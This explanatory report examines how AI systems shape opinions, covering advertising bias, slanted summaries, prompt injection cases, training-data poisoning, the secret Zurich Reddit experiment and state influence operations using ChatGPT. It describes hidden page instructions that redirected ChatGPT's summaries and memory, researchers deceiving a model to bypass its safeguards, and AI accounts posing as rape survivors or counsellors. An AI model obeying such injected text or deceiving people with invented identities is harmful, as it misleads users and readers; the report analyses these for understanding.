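A labelled advertisement can still influence a model's answer if the model can read it. Mahmud Omar and colleagues gave 12 models medical cases, either alone or directly after a clearly labelled drug advertisement. The models chose the advertised drug 35.0% of the time without the advertisement and 47.6% with it. When they chose it in open answers, they mentioned the advertisement only 29.9% of the time, as HealthDay's *Advertising Influences Large Language Models' Drug Choices* (2026) reports. The advertisements did not lead the models to recommend unsupported treatments, according to HealthDay's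 *AI Health Advice Can Be Influenced By Drug Advertising, Study Warns* (2026). The models shifted between reasonable options, so a doctor checking a single answer would probably not notice the advertisement's influence.

That experiment suggests that the promise of separation depends on keeping advertisements out of all the model's input, including earlier parts of the conversation. It did not test ChatGPT's advertising system.

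The promise is difficult to check from outside. Qiu and Mei define commercial influence by comparison with what the same user would have been offered or chosen without the intervention. The neutral chat supplied that comparison in the bookshop experiment, but an outside auditor usually cannot run a commercial assistant with the sponsor's influence removed.

Companies may also have a financial reason to blur the line between advertisements and answers if separate advertisements sell poorly and persuasion inside the answer sells well. In a working paper by Maximilian Kaiser and Christian Schulze, 0.37% of American visits from ChatGPT advertisements led to a purchase, compared with 1.17% from paid search. Search Engine Journal's *Google Search Ad Visits Out-Earned ChatGPT Ads In U.S* reports that 73 of the 87 advertisers that used both got no sales from their ChatGPT advertisements. OpenAI's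 *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) reports an annual advertising revenue rate of $1 billion, repeats the promise to keep advertisements separate from answers, and says the company will explore "more native" ways for businesses to interact with users.

### Slant without a sponsor

Answers can also lean to one side when nobody has paid or asked for it. In *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*, Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026) had 1,912 Americans read about the 1919 Seattle general strike and the 1968 student protests for ethnic studies. Participants read either Wikipedia summaries or GPT-4o's default, liberal or conservative summaries. All the AI summaries were factually accurate. Readers then gave their opinions on related issues, such as whether strikes are appropriate, on a scale from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely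 liberal).

| Summary | Average opinion | Difference from Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 3.47 | – |
| GPT-4o, default | 3.57 | +0.10 |
| GPT-4o, liberal | 3.67 | +0.21 |
| GPT-4o, conservative | 3.36 | −0.11 |

The default summary moved opinions about half as far as the deliberately liberal one. The shift was small, equivalent to about 2.5 points on a 0–100 scale, and the researchers found no reliable effect in any group when they looked at liberals, moderates and conservatives separately. Wikipedia, the source used for comparison, is not a neutral standard, so the difference between the two sources doesn't show which one is slanted. Both events were protests that the political left tends to view favourably, but the researchers found a similar liberal framing in GPT-4o's summaries of other events, including anti-union protests.

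Even a small slant in a popular assistant could matter, because users bring it their own questions and the same slant could appear in millions of answers.

It is less clear how often assistants use persuasive techniques in everyday conversations. *Spontaneous Persuasion* (Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra, 2026) simulated 6,000 conversations with five models, covering marketing, politics, mental health and general explanations. In the conversations that did not include an instruction to persuade, 7,654 of 7,657 model replies contained a persuasive technique, compared with 63.4% of popular human comments on the same questions on Reddit.

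That result reflects the breadth of the definition more than the danger. The most common technique, "logical appeal", appeared in 68.9% of replies, and almost any answer that gives a reason would count. The users were also simulated, so the audit could not measure whether anyone changed their mind. More usefully, the audit found that an instruction to persuade changed the mix of techniques. Selective framing became 18.4 percentage points more common, while prompts to reflect on the question fell by 17.6 points. An auditor could look for a similar change in an assistant whose instructions are secret.

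### Planted pages and hidden instructions

Outsiders can tilt an assistant's answers without access to the company that runs it. Many assistants search the web, select a few pages and summarise them, so anyone who publishes one of those pages can affect the answer. This works best on subjects that few other pages cover. Qiu and Mei cite research in which sellers increased their market share among AI shopping agents by changing their product descriptions. Some of this resembles ordinary search engine optimisation, and a clearer product description may help the buyer.

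Text on the web can also enter the training data of future models. In October 2025, Anthropic, AISI and the Alan Turing Institute reported that about 250 planted documents were enough to give models of very different sizes a hidden fault. This shows that an attacker can plant such a fault without controlling a large share of the training data. But the fault only made the models produce gibberish after a particular phrase, so the result is not evidence that so few documents could change the opinions a model expresses.

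A planted instruction, known as a prompt injection, works differently. An LLM receives its user's request and the contents of a web page as one stream of text, and it may mistake a sentence on the page for a command. There are several documented cases:

- In December 2024, the Guardian tested ChatGPT's search tool on a mock product page with negative reviews. When the page also contained hidden instructions to praise the product, the summary was entirely positive.
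- In July 2025, the newspaper Nikkei found hidden requests for favourable reviews in 17 research papers, aimed at referees who use AI.
- In February 2026, Microsoft reported that 31 companies had used "Summarize with AI" buttons to plant instructions in assistants' memories, so that the assistants would favour those companies later.

Developers can remove hidden text, give more weight to established sources, show users where a claim came from, and have the assistant ask for confirmation before it acts on what it has read. They also train models to prioritize instructions from the developer and operator over the user's, and to give text from web pages the lowest priority. These measures make attacks harder but do not stop all of them. OpenAI wrote in December 2025 that prompt injection is unlikely ever to be fully solved.

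Ranking instructions by their source also has a drawback for users. Maier and colleagues point out that a sponsorship instruction works because of the operator's privileged position. The same training that helps a model ignore instructions on a stranger's web page can therefore make it favour a sponsor over its user.

### The dispute over the Pravda network

The best-known suspected attempt to influence chatbots through planted pages is the Pravda network, a group of about 150 websites that republish pro-Russian material in dozens of languages. The sites have few human readers, so in 2025 the American Sunlight Project, a research group, suggested that the sites might really be aimed at AI systems, a practice it called "LLM grooming".

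NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, tested ten chatbots in early 2025 on 15 false claims that the Pravda network had spread. The chatbots repeated the claims in about a third of their answers. *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025) found a much smaller problem, with four chatbots repeating disinformation in 5% of answers and referring to Pravda sites in 8%. These references appeared mainly in answers on narrow subjects with little reliable coverage, which the researchers call data voids.

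The two audits used different kinds of questions. NewsGuard started from claims that the network was known to promote, and some of its prompts assumed the claim was true or asked for an article supporting it. Such prompts test how a chatbot responds to misuse, but they overstate how often an ordinary user would see these claims repeated. Repeating a claim also doesn't prove that the chatbot got it from Pravda, because the network copies material that appears elsewhere. Links to Pravda articles are better evidence of the source, and the two audits' results are closer on this measure. NewsGuard found such links in 56 of its 450 answers, or about 12%.

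These links show that chatbots sometimes retrieve Pravda pages, but they don't show that the network has changed what the models learned in training. A developer can block a known site from search results in a day, but removing its influence from a trained model is much harder. If data voids are the main cause, reliable outlets can also help by covering obscure false claims before the network's pages are almost all an assistant can find. Both audits date from 2025, so their rates may not hold for current chatbots, and neither measured whether the answers changed anyone's beliefs.

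## Undisclosed AI accounts on Reddit's r/changemyview

People who use a shopping assistant or an AI search tool know that a machine is answering them, but on a discussion forum an AI system can pass for another member. From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers linked to the University of Zurich secretly ran AI accounts on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum with about 3.8 million members, to test whether the accounts could change people's minds.

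Members of the forum post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. When a reply persuades the poster to reconsider, even in part, the poster awards it a "delta". The forum therefore gave the researchers people who had asked for counterarguments and a public record of which arguments worked. Its rules banned undisclosed AI comments. The researchers told the forum's volunteer moderators only after the experiment, in March 2025. The moderators told members on 26 April in a post titled *META* (CMV Mod Team, 2025).

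### How the accounts produced a reply

The researchers described their method in *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), an anonymous draft that they later withdrew. Each new post on the forum went through six steps:

1. A model with web search filtered out posts that required knowledge of events after 2023, which the other models might lack.
2. The system assigned the post at random to one of three conditions, keeping the mix of topics and reading difficulty similar across them.
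3. In the personalised condition only, a model read the poster's last 100 posts and comments and guessed their gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics.
4. Language models drafted 16 replies.
5. Another model compared the drafts in a knockout tournament until one was left.
6. An account posted the winning draft after a random delay of at least ten minutes, and typically about 15.

The models saw only the post in the generic condition, and also saw the guessed traits in the personalised condition. Both conditions used GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B. The third condition, "community aligned", used a version of GPT-4o that the researchers had fine-tuned on earlier comments that won deltas.

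In the prompt for the profiling step, the researchers falsely told the model that the users had given informed consent, so it should not worry about ethics or privacy, as 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* shows. The political scientist Kevin Munger argues in *do not worry about ethical implications* that they lied to the model to get around its safeguards.

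A member of the team also reviewed the comments. According to the plan Munger quotes, this could happen shortly after a comment was posted, and the reviewer would delete any comment that was ethically problematic or mentioned being AI-generated.

In the draft, the researchers say that no user ever suggested that an AI had written the comments. But within two weeks, Reddit's own systems had hidden the posts of 21 of the researchers' original 34 accounts from other users, according to The Washington Post's *Reddit slams ‘unethical experiment’ that deployed secret AI bots in forum* (2025). The other 13 kept posting, with about 10 to 15 comments a day in a forum that receives about 7,000.

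### What the withdrawn draft reported

The researchers compared how often the AI comments earned a delta with the rate for human comments that replied directly to a post.

| Comments | Share that earned a delta | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| AI, personalised | 18.0% | 13–25% |
| AI, generic | 16.8% | 12–23% |
| AI, community aligned | 9.0% | 5–14% |
| Human | 2.7% | 2–3% |

The personalised and generic conditions had results too close to tell apart, which fits the small effect of personal data in controlled studies. The fine-tuned condition, which was trained to imitate successful persuaders, did worst. Such training had not helped in the British experiments either, but here the fine-tuned condition also used a different set of models, so the training may not be the cause.

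The researchers placed the personalised condition in the 99th percentile of the forum's users and said this approached thresholds that experts link to existential risks from AI. The evidence is much too weak to support the claim about existential risks.

The experiment randomized among the three AI conditions, but not between AI and people. Human members chose which posts to answer and how hard to try, and many probably wrote a few quick lines, while the AI accounts always posted the best of 16 drafts. Munger objects that the comparison controls for neither effort nor truth. The comparison may still show how such an operation would do against ordinary forum users, but it cannot show that AI argues better than a person who tries equally hard.

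The researchers also left out more than half of the posts they commented on, analysing only the 478 of 1,061 that nobody later deleted. Munger points out that this could bias the result, since people may be more likely to delete a discussion that went badly, and thinks it could explain the whole effect. A rough calculation suggests that it doesn't. If the three conditions were about equal in size, the 478 posts produced about 70 deltas. Even if the other 583 had produced none, the AI accounts would have earned a delta on 6.6% of posts, still more than twice the human rate. The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* reports 137 deltas for 1,783 comments, a similar rate of 7.7%.

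A delta is also an uncertain sign of persuasion. It can mark a small concession or a complete change of mind, and nobody followed up with the posters to see whether their views had stayed changed. The forum attracts people who are willing to reconsider and encourages them to thank those who make them think, and an influence campaign would rarely find such a receptive audience.

Some of the posters and rival commenters may not have been human. The Atlantic's *‘The Worst Internet-Research Ethics Violation I Have Ever Seen’* (2025) notes that the comparison between the AI accounts and human commenters assumes nobody else was using AI to improve their arguments. If many commenters were, the human success rate partly reflects AI help. If some posters were bots, the deltas they awarded are not evidence that anyone changed their mind.

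After protests, partly over the lack of consent, the researchers agreed not to publish, so no journal's referees have examined their data or code. The lack of consent did not in itself distort the count of deltas.

### Invented lives as arguments

The surviving comments show AI accounts claiming false identities and personal experiences, a tactic that an openly labelled chatbot could hardly use. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* documents examples. One account posed as a male survivor of statutory rape who had been 15 when a 22-year-old woman targeted him. Another criticised the Black Lives Matter movement "as a Black man", and a third claimed to work at a domestic violence shelter.

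The researchers had allowed the model to make up a persona and past experiences but not to lie about "facts and real events", according to a planned prompt quoted in Willison (2025), *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments*. In an argument, however, invented experiences can also mislead readers about facts. One account claimed to have a Hispanic wife whose immigrant relatives had never voted Republican, yet nearly all favoured tight immigration control. Readers would take this as evidence about what immigrants think, though the family did not exist.

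Personal testimony is persuasive partly because the speaker seems to know something the listener doesn't. Unlike a statistic, it is also nearly impossible to check, because readers can't verify what an anonymous stranger says about a wife and may feel it would be cruel to question a rape survivor. State-run personas also rely on deceiving readers about who is speaking.

Willison also thinks the invented stories undermine the comparison with people. The draft may show only that debaters who can invent a personal history do better than those who stick to their real one, whether or not they are machines. Some human members surely invent things too, but they don't have a prompt encouraging them to in every discussion.

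Jaidka and Ahmed (2026), in *How Far Did They Go?*, measured how common such tactics were. They used the model Llama 3.3 to label 1,532 of the AI comments, which Reddit had allowed the moderators to release.

| Feature of the comment | Share of comments |
|---|---|
| Disagrees with or corrects the poster | 93.3% |
| Cites an outside authority, such as a study or a law | 74.8% |
| Agrees with or concedes something to the poster | 72.6% |
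| Appeals to personal experience | 64.7% |
| Refers to a social identity, such as age or nationality | 46.1% |
| Adopts an identity for the writer | 42.9% |
| Claims formal credentials | 3.9% |

At least one of the two identity features appeared in 67.2% of comments, but the share with a fake persona is closer to 42.9%. "Identity targeting" is a broad category that includes, for example, a comment on relations between the United States and Europe that mentions American tourists. Claims of experience were more common than adopted identities because a writer can say "I've met construction workers who understand politics" without claiming to belong to any group. Such claims are also invented when an LLM makes them, because it has not met anyone.

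In earlier studies of the forum that Jaidka and Ahmed cite, most human counterarguments did not appeal to any authority. Those that did relied more on personal experience than on outside sources, and people agreed and disagreed about equally often. The AI comments, by contrast, combined far more outside sources with frequent claims of personal experience. This resembles the British finding that models present a lot of evidence, except that the AI comments also included invented personal experience.

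But the human figures come from other discussions, so some of the contrast may reflect differences in topic or coding. Jaidka and Ahmed want a comparison with human comments from the same threads.

The labels may also contain errors. The researchers reviewed 100 examples of the identity labels and found no systematic errors. They also had the model look for mental shortcuts, and found that 43.8% of comments used a vivid case as evidence of how common something is. Two people checked 400 of these labels and agreed with the model about 95% of the time. But the researchers had already used those 400 examples to improve the model's instructions, so it would probably do somewhat worse on new ones.

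A content analysis like this can show what the accounts wrote and how often, but not which tactics changed anyone's mind. The released comments are not labeled with the condition or model that produced them, and Jaidka and Ahmed did not link individual comments to deltas. They also recorded when a comment cited a study, but did not check whether the study exists.

Linking the comments to deltas would help only a little. A post about sexual violence is more likely to draw personal stories than one about tax, and its author may also be easier or harder to persuade. When a tactic appears in 93% of comments, there are few comments without it to compare. To measure the effect of an invented experience, researchers would have to write one argument in two versions, with and without the story, and assign readers to them at random.

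### The dispute over consent

The researchers argued that they had to keep the forum's members unaware because paid volunteers who know they are in a study may behave differently from people who meet a malicious bot in ordinary life. They also pointed out that posters had asked for counterarguments, a person had reviewed the comments, and an ethics committee had looked at the project. In a reply quoted in Engadget's *Researchers secretly experimented on Reddit users with AI-generated comments*, they said the study's likely benefits "substantially outweigh its risks".

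Some ethicists accept part of this reasoning. Angeliki Kerasidou, a bioethicist at Oxford, told The Washington Post that deception can be justified when research has high social value, though she criticised the team for not involving the community. A 2015 post at Harvard's Petrie-Flom Center defends experiments without consent more generally, arguing that a company may act more ethically by testing two versions of a product than by imposing an untested one on everyone. That argument gives the Zurich team little support, because the members would not otherwise have received comments from its bots.

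The moderators said they would have refused permission. They objected that the researchers had profiled members and used false identities. They also accused the researchers of switching from the "values based arguments" that the ethics committee had reviewed to personalised ones without consulting the committee again. They rejected the claim that the study's methods were necessary, because OpenAI had tested its models on a downloaded copy of the forum's discussions without involving live users.

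Much of the criticism concerned harm to the forum rather than to individual posters. In Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), Sara Gilbert of Cornell University asks whether the forum can still serve its purpose if members suspect they are debating bots. The Coalition for Independent Technology Research's *A Case For Ethical and Transparent Research Experiments in the Public Interest* (2025) adds that the bots misrepresented the marginalised groups they impersonated, and warns that companies use such scandals as an excuse to restrict legitimate research.

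Samia Hurst, a bioethicist at the University of Geneva, says in Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025) that researchers may forgo consent if the risk is no greater than in daily life, no other method can answer the question, and the knowledge is worth it. She adds that they must then tell participants as soon as possible and let them withdraw their data, and that research inside a community also needs permission from those who run it.

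By these standards the experiment fails on at least two counts. The team never asked the moderators, and Hurst thinks that posing as a trauma therapist probably made the study more than low-risk. The researchers were right that people who expect a bot can't react as unsuspecting users would. But that is a better reason for hiding some details from participants than for overriding a community that had already banned undisclosed AI. Hurst also admits that, as a committee member, she might not have foreseen the personas.

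### How the institutions responded

Reddit banned the remaining accounts. Its chief legal officer, Ben Lee, called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level" and announced formal legal demands. The company later said it had improved its detection tools, according to Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*. Pursuit's *We can’t tell if we’re being persuaded* raises the question of why Reddit waited for the moderators to complain before banning the accounts, if it could detect them during the study. In November 2026, Reddit still asked users to prove they were human only when it suspected a bot, according to Novaknown's *Reddit Sells 'Human Conversation' It Doesn't Check Is Human* (2026).

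The university's ethics committee reviewed the plan in April 2024 and called it "exceptionally challenging". According to Retraction Watch's *AI-Reddit study leader gets warning* (2025), the committee advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and follow the platform's rules, but its advice was not binding. After the moderators complained, the university gave the principal investigator a formal warning, but told the moderators that the risks were minimal and the insights too important to suppress.

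After the public outcry, the university promised stricter reviews and coordination with online communities. It also told Swissinfo (*How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries*) that the lead researcher had left in September 2024, before the experiment began, and that none of its staff or students worked on the project while it ran. The researchers, who said they had received dozens of death threats, eventually issued a full apology.

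### Studying the question without secret accounts

Other researchers have studied parts of the same question without secret accounts. *I understand your perspective* (2026), an analysis of how LLMs persuade, uses an archive of the forum from before 2016. The cleaned archive has about 20,000 posts and 1.2 million comments. An LLM could not have written any of them, so the human comments used for comparison include none from hidden bots, but the archived posters cannot react to a new argument.

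Researchers can also label AI accounts openly. *Truth Sleuth and Trend Bender* (2025) describes an account that identified itself as an AI and posted fact-checks under YouTube videos. YouTube removed many of its first comments, perhaps because they contained links or disclosed that they came from a bot. Later comments drew some likes and debate, but one user replied only "CHATGPT" with laughing emojis. Labelling the account avoids deceiving viewers about what it is, but they still had not agreed to take part, and the label changes what the Zurich team wanted to measure.

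Experiments with recruited participants can hide much more. The British researchers did not tell people whether their conversation partner was human, and Kalla concealed his chatbot's political aim for eight weeks. Neither design reproduces a forum where a stranger with a made-up past answers a personal post. A closer substitute would be a private forum whose members agree in advance that some accounts may deceive them, and learn afterwards which ones did. Members would be more suspicious than ordinary Reddit users, so the measured effect would probably be smaller than the effect on Reddit. But the researchers could randomise the invented stories and ask people later whether their opinions had really changed.

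## State-linked influence operations that use AI

Unlike the Zurich researchers, who ran secret accounts on Reddit to measure persuasion, governments and their contractors run covert accounts for political ends and don't publish results. Outsiders therefore usually learn of an influence operation (a coordinated effort to sway a public while hiding who is behind it) only when someone exposes it. AI developers now expose some of these operations, because operators who use a commercial chatbot send their requests to the company that runs it. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published on 8 October 2026, describes one operation from Iran and one from Russia, which reached further than any other that OpenAI has disrupted.

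### Dark Clark, a Russian front with real employees

The Russian operators mainly wanted to damage Ukraine's reputation in Latin America, and some of their activity concerned politics in Argentina and Bolivia. OpenAI named the operation Dark Clark after Mia Clark, the invented head of its front organisation, the Social Research Center. Antoniuk (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that the centre presented itself as a research platform on the Indian diaspora in Latin America and India's relations with the region.

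The operators used Clark's name to hire researchers in Latin America, pay them and give them assignments. The researchers interviewed regional experts and wrote reports, apparently without knowing that they worked for Russians. Lautman reports in *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin’s Network* that the centre published more than 60 articles, many of them original research. According to Johnson (2026) in *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks*, the operators had used ChatGPT to write reports about the centre's wage scales, hiring and firing, which led OpenAI to conclude that they probably controlled the centre.

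Honest articles about India do little by themselves to turn anyone against Ukraine, so they probably served to build a reputation that the operators could use later. The International Burke Institute, a front that OpenAI exposed in August 2026, sought a reputation with less effort. It called itself an expert community based in Israel, but 34 of 36 articles in a sample came from elsewhere, according to Avcıoğlu (2026), in *OpenAI shuts down Russia-linked ChatGPT accounts over ‘covert influence campaign’*. The institute also listed at least three current and former experts of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think-tank. None of them had heard of it, according to the council's *The influence operation that ran on borrowed reputations*. A suspicious reader could have exposed the Burke Institute by searching for a copied paragraph or phoning a listed expert, but neither check would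 have exposed the Social Research Center.

The operators also forged messages and recordings. According to their internal reports, in May 2026 they set up an email address that seemed to belong to the education authority in Lima, Peru, and used it to tell schools to hold events about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera. Bandera led a Ukrainian nationalist movement that sided with the Nazis and killed Poles and Jews. According to WXXI News' *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns*, a Peruvian outlet reported that one school had held such an event, the story reached the Polish press, and a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament suggested barring people who profess support for Bandera from entering Poland.

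Glavcom's *Від фальшивих листів до аудіофейків* describes a similar hoax in Ecuador. The operators said they had used another forged address to get schools to hold a ceremony of loyalty to President Daniel Noboa and Erik Prince, the founder of the private military company Blackwater. OpenAI found matching reports in the Ecuadorian media and a denial by the education ministry. The operators also spread two fake recordings, one of the Ukrainian consul insulting Ecuadorians and one of a Bolivian water company employee warning that the government was about to cut off water to La Paz. The second came out during anti-government protests in May, and the Bolivian government issued a denial.

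AI did little of this work. People ran the centre, did its research and organised the school events. The operators mostly used ChatGPT to write reports to an unknown superior, and in most cases OpenAI did not see them use its models to create campaign content, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). They also used ChatGPT to translate and edit texts and to forge some "leaked" documents.

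The method also predates chatbots. The Record reported that the US State Department had described a Russian campaign that hired unwitting local journalists in Latin America to adapt and publish content written in Russia. OpenAI compared the Social Research Center to a 2020 operation in which people linked to Russia's Internet Research Agency, known for interfering in the 2016 US election, posed as an independent news outlet.

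### Bogus Bylines and its seven invented journalists

In the Iranian operation, which OpenAI called Bogus Bylines, the operators relied more on AI. They invented seven Western journalists and offered real publications articles under those names about the conflict between the United States and Iran. Almost 100 articles appeared in about a dozen outlets between July 2025 and October 2026, and they appeared more often after the war began in 2026, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026).

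Digital Trends' *ChatGPT is already being weaponized to publish war propaganda in US newsrooms* describes the routine the operators followed. They gave ChatGPT an English draft and a publication's submission requirements, and asked for edits. After approving the changes, they had it write an email pitching the article to the editor. ChatGPT also wrote a biography for at least one of the journalists. Digital Trends calls the articles AI-generated, but the operators started with a draft, so a person may have written much of the text.

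One article reached the Port St. Joe Star, a Florida newspaper, through PeaceVoice, which had supplied it with articles for years. The publisher did not check the writer's identity because he trusted PeaceVoice. One of the invented journalists posted in the community section of the progressive site Daily Kos, where anyone can post and staff do not review posts in advance. The London-based Middle East Monitor published at least 21 articles by four of the invented journalists. It has almost two million Facebook followers, according to Hindustan Times' *Iranian operatives used AI to plant fake stories in US media*, though that figure does not show how many people read the articles.

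The operators also had ChatGPT write social media comments in English and Persian, some of them posing as readers' reactions to news about the war. CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation* reports that these comments typically drew fewer than a hundred likes, views or replies, many of them from the operation's own accounts. The operators, using the same AI, therefore did far better when an editor published their work for an existing audience.

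| | Dark Clark | Bogus Bylines |
|---|---|---|
| Main use of ChatGPT | Reports to a superior | Editing articles, pitching them and writing comments |
| Main work by people | Running the centre, doing its research, tricking schools | Approving edits, dealing with editors, running the journalists' accounts |
| Route to the public | Schools, local media, then foreign media | Small and medium-sized publications |
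| OpenAI's rating | 5 | 4 for articles, 2 for comments |

Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, told NPR (in a story republished by WXXI News) that AI helped the Iranians write English that editors accepted, as well as saving them work. He thinks a similar operation would have found this much harder a few years ago. Fluent English is a much larger advantage for a small contractor than for a government that can hire translators.

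Operators can also pay to place articles. In leaked documents that Forbidden Stories obtained, agents of a Russian network called "the Company" claim to have placed about 250 articles in more than 20 Argentinian outlets between June and October 2024, on a budget of around $280,000, or about $1,120 per article. If the claim is accurate, a chatbot that writes acceptable pitches could save an operator a lot of money, although an article in a small foreign affairs magazine may be worth less than one in a national newspaper.

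### The Breakout Scale

OpenAI rates operations on the Breakout Scale, which measures how far an operation's material spreads from where the operators first post it. Ben Nimmo, who later became an investigator at OpenAI, set out the scale in a 2020 paper for the Brookings Institution, *The Breakout Scale*.

| Category | How far the material spreads |
|---|---|
| 1 | It stays on one platform and within one community. |
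| 2 | It appears on several platforms but does not spread to new communities, or spreads to several communities on one platform. |
| 3 | It spreads to several communities on several platforms. |
| 4 | It leaves social media, and established media carry it. |
| 5 | Politicians, celebrities or other prominent people amplify it. |
| 6 | It leads to a policy response or other concrete action, or includes a call for violence. |

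OpenAI put Dark Clark in Category 5 because it had probably led politicians in several countries to comment publicly. The clearest example is the Polish politician who proposed a ban. The proposal did not lead to a ban, so it falls short of Category 6. The school events fit the rating less well, since they were concrete actions that the forged emails caused. OpenAI seems to have treated them as part of the hoax rather than as a public response to it.

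Earlier ratings were much lower. OpenAI's *AI and Covert Influence Operations* (2024) covers five operations from May 2024, none rated above Category 2. Their operators had used ChatGPT to write comments and articles, invent names and biographies for social media accounts, and fix simple computer code, according to OpenAI's *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations*. A Russian operation that OpenAI called Stop News reached Category 3 in October 2024. Despite a ban on its accounts, it returned a year later with content aimed at Africa and Britain, according to OpenAI's *Operation “Stop News”* (2025).

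The two China-linked campaigns in OpenAI's June 2026 report, *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026), were rated only 1. One criticised American data centres, and the other attacked US tariffs and technology policy. In OpenAI's *“Data Center Bandwagon” Campaign* (2026), the operators wrote their prompts in Simplified Chinese and asked for posts in English and Chinese that would appear to come from Americans of various backgrounds. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) also describes operators who posed as Chinese immigrants in the United States, including students, mothers and clerks. They asked for insults aimed at the dissident Li Ying, which the models refused to write.

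These campaigns had better models than the operators of 2024 and still reached almost nobody. Dark Clark used AI mostly for paperwork but got the highest rating because it distributed its material better. Nimmo had already told NPR (republished by Michigan Public, 2024) that AI helps operators produce and translate content but doesn't help them put it in front of people credibly. OpenAI similarly concludes from the 30 covert operations it has exposed that those that get material into real media tend to reach further than those that rely on fake accounts. Election campaigns that use chatbots face a similar problem when few voters reply to their messages.

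The scale measures reach, so a high rating does not mean that an operation changed anyone's opinion. A politician who repeats a story about Bandera's admirers may already have disliked them, and an official denial may reach more people than the rumour did. The rating also reflects an operation's most successful episode, so one forgery that a politician mentions would put an operation in Category 5 even if dozens of others failed.

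### How reliable the record is

Much of what OpenAI knows about Dark Clark comes from reports that the operators wrote to impress a superior. They sometimes asked ChatGPT to find incidents in the target countries that they could take credit for, even if they had played no part in them. The Iranian operators used a misleading calculation to measure the impact of their comments.

OpenAI therefore looked for outside evidence, such as news stories, fact-checks and official denials, and found it for only some of the claims. Such evidence shows that an event took place, but not always that the operators caused it. An operator could have read about a school event in the newspaper and then claimed credit for it. The claims about hoaxes are more convincing when a report describes details that were not public, or when OpenAI has the forged text that later circulated.

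Attribution is also uncertain. OpenAI traced each operation to a country but linked neither to a government agency. The Iranian one looked like the work of a contractor. The Russian operators asked about Politology far more often than about any other Russian organisation. Politology is a successor to the Wagner mercenary group and another name for the network behind the Argentinian articles. Their interest suggests a connection, but they may have been studying a competitor. Lautman notes reports that Russia's foreign intelligence service now controls the network, but this would tie Dark Clark to the agency only if Dark Clark belonged to the network.

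The evidence is also limited because OpenAI is reporting on its own customers. It chooses which cases to publish and did not disclose how many accounts were involved in these two. It has a commercial interest in appearing vigilant, and perhaps also in showing that its product gave propagandists little help. Journalists and the Council on Foreign Relations could check the published articles and the lists of experts, but not how much of the work ChatGPT had done, because outsiders cannot read the prompts.

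The cases are also a biased sample. Some of the operators used an American company's chatbot for secret work and described that work to it. More careful operators can run an open model on their own computers, where no developer sees their requests, and the British experiments suggest that this need not make their messages much less persuasive. The 30 exposed operations show what some operators do, but not how common AI-assisted operations are. The lack of a trace also doesn't prove that better hidden operations exist.

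### The GoLaxy documents

Leaked documents from a supplier avoid some of these problems because they can describe tools that never use an American company's servers. Vanderbilt University holds 399 pages of documents from GoLaxy, a Beijing technology company with roots in the Chinese Academy of Sciences, a state research body. Vanderbilt researchers Brett Goldstein and Brett Benson presented the collection in a New York Times essay, *The Era of A.I. Propaganda Has Arrived, and America Must Act* (2025).

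The documents describe a product called the Smart Propaganda System, or GoPro. It collects social media posts to follow debates and profile individuals, including their values and views. It then produces messages suited to those people, posts them through realistic personas, and adjusts later messages based on the responses. Ordinary marketing firms also collect data, test messages and revise them, but this system differs in its hidden identities and political aims.

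According to Goldstein and Benson, GoLaxy had compiled profiles of at least 117 members of Congress and more than 2,000 other American public figures. They also say the documents describe work in Hong Kong around the 2020 national security law, and in Taiwan before its 2024 election. GoLaxy told the New York Times that it had not built a bot network or psychological profiles, and had not worked on elections or Hong Kong.

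Some of these claims are better supported than others. The documents are good evidence of what GoLaxy wanted to build and sell. They are also fair evidence that it gathered data on particular people, although a "profile" can be anything from a few public posts with a label to a detailed account of someone's fears. A profile of a senator does not show that any persona contacted the senator, and Goldstein and Benson did not identify a campaign that the company had run in the United States. For Hong Kong and Taiwan, the evidence is mainly the company's own account of its work.

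The documents give even less reason to believe that the system persuades people. A company that describes its product to customers has the same incentive to exaggerate as an operator who reports to a superior. The British experiments also give only weak support for the system's central selling point, messages fitted to each person's psychology. Profiles could still be useful for other purposes, such as finding the people who lead a debate or choosing whom to harass.

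To show that GoLaxy ran an operation like the one in the documents, investigators would need to find accounts that behaved as the documents describe and evidence linking them to GoLaxy, such as a shared server or a payment. They could then measure how many real people had seen the posts.

### AI swarms and false consensus

A system like the one GoLaxy describes could run many personas together. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2026) warn in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, a policy article in *Science*, that such groups of personas could make a fringe opinion look like public consensus. They define a malicious AI swarm as a set of AI-controlled personas that have lasting identities and memories, coordinate towards shared goals while varying what they write, and adapt to people's reactions. A swarm needs little human supervision and can work across several platforms.

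Older botnets mostly repeated the same messages, which made them easy to recognise. In a swarm of AI personas, one could pose as a nurse and post about gardening for months before mentioning politics. Another could disagree with her on details but concede the main point. The swarm can try several arguments in different communities and pass the ones that get the most replies to its other personas.

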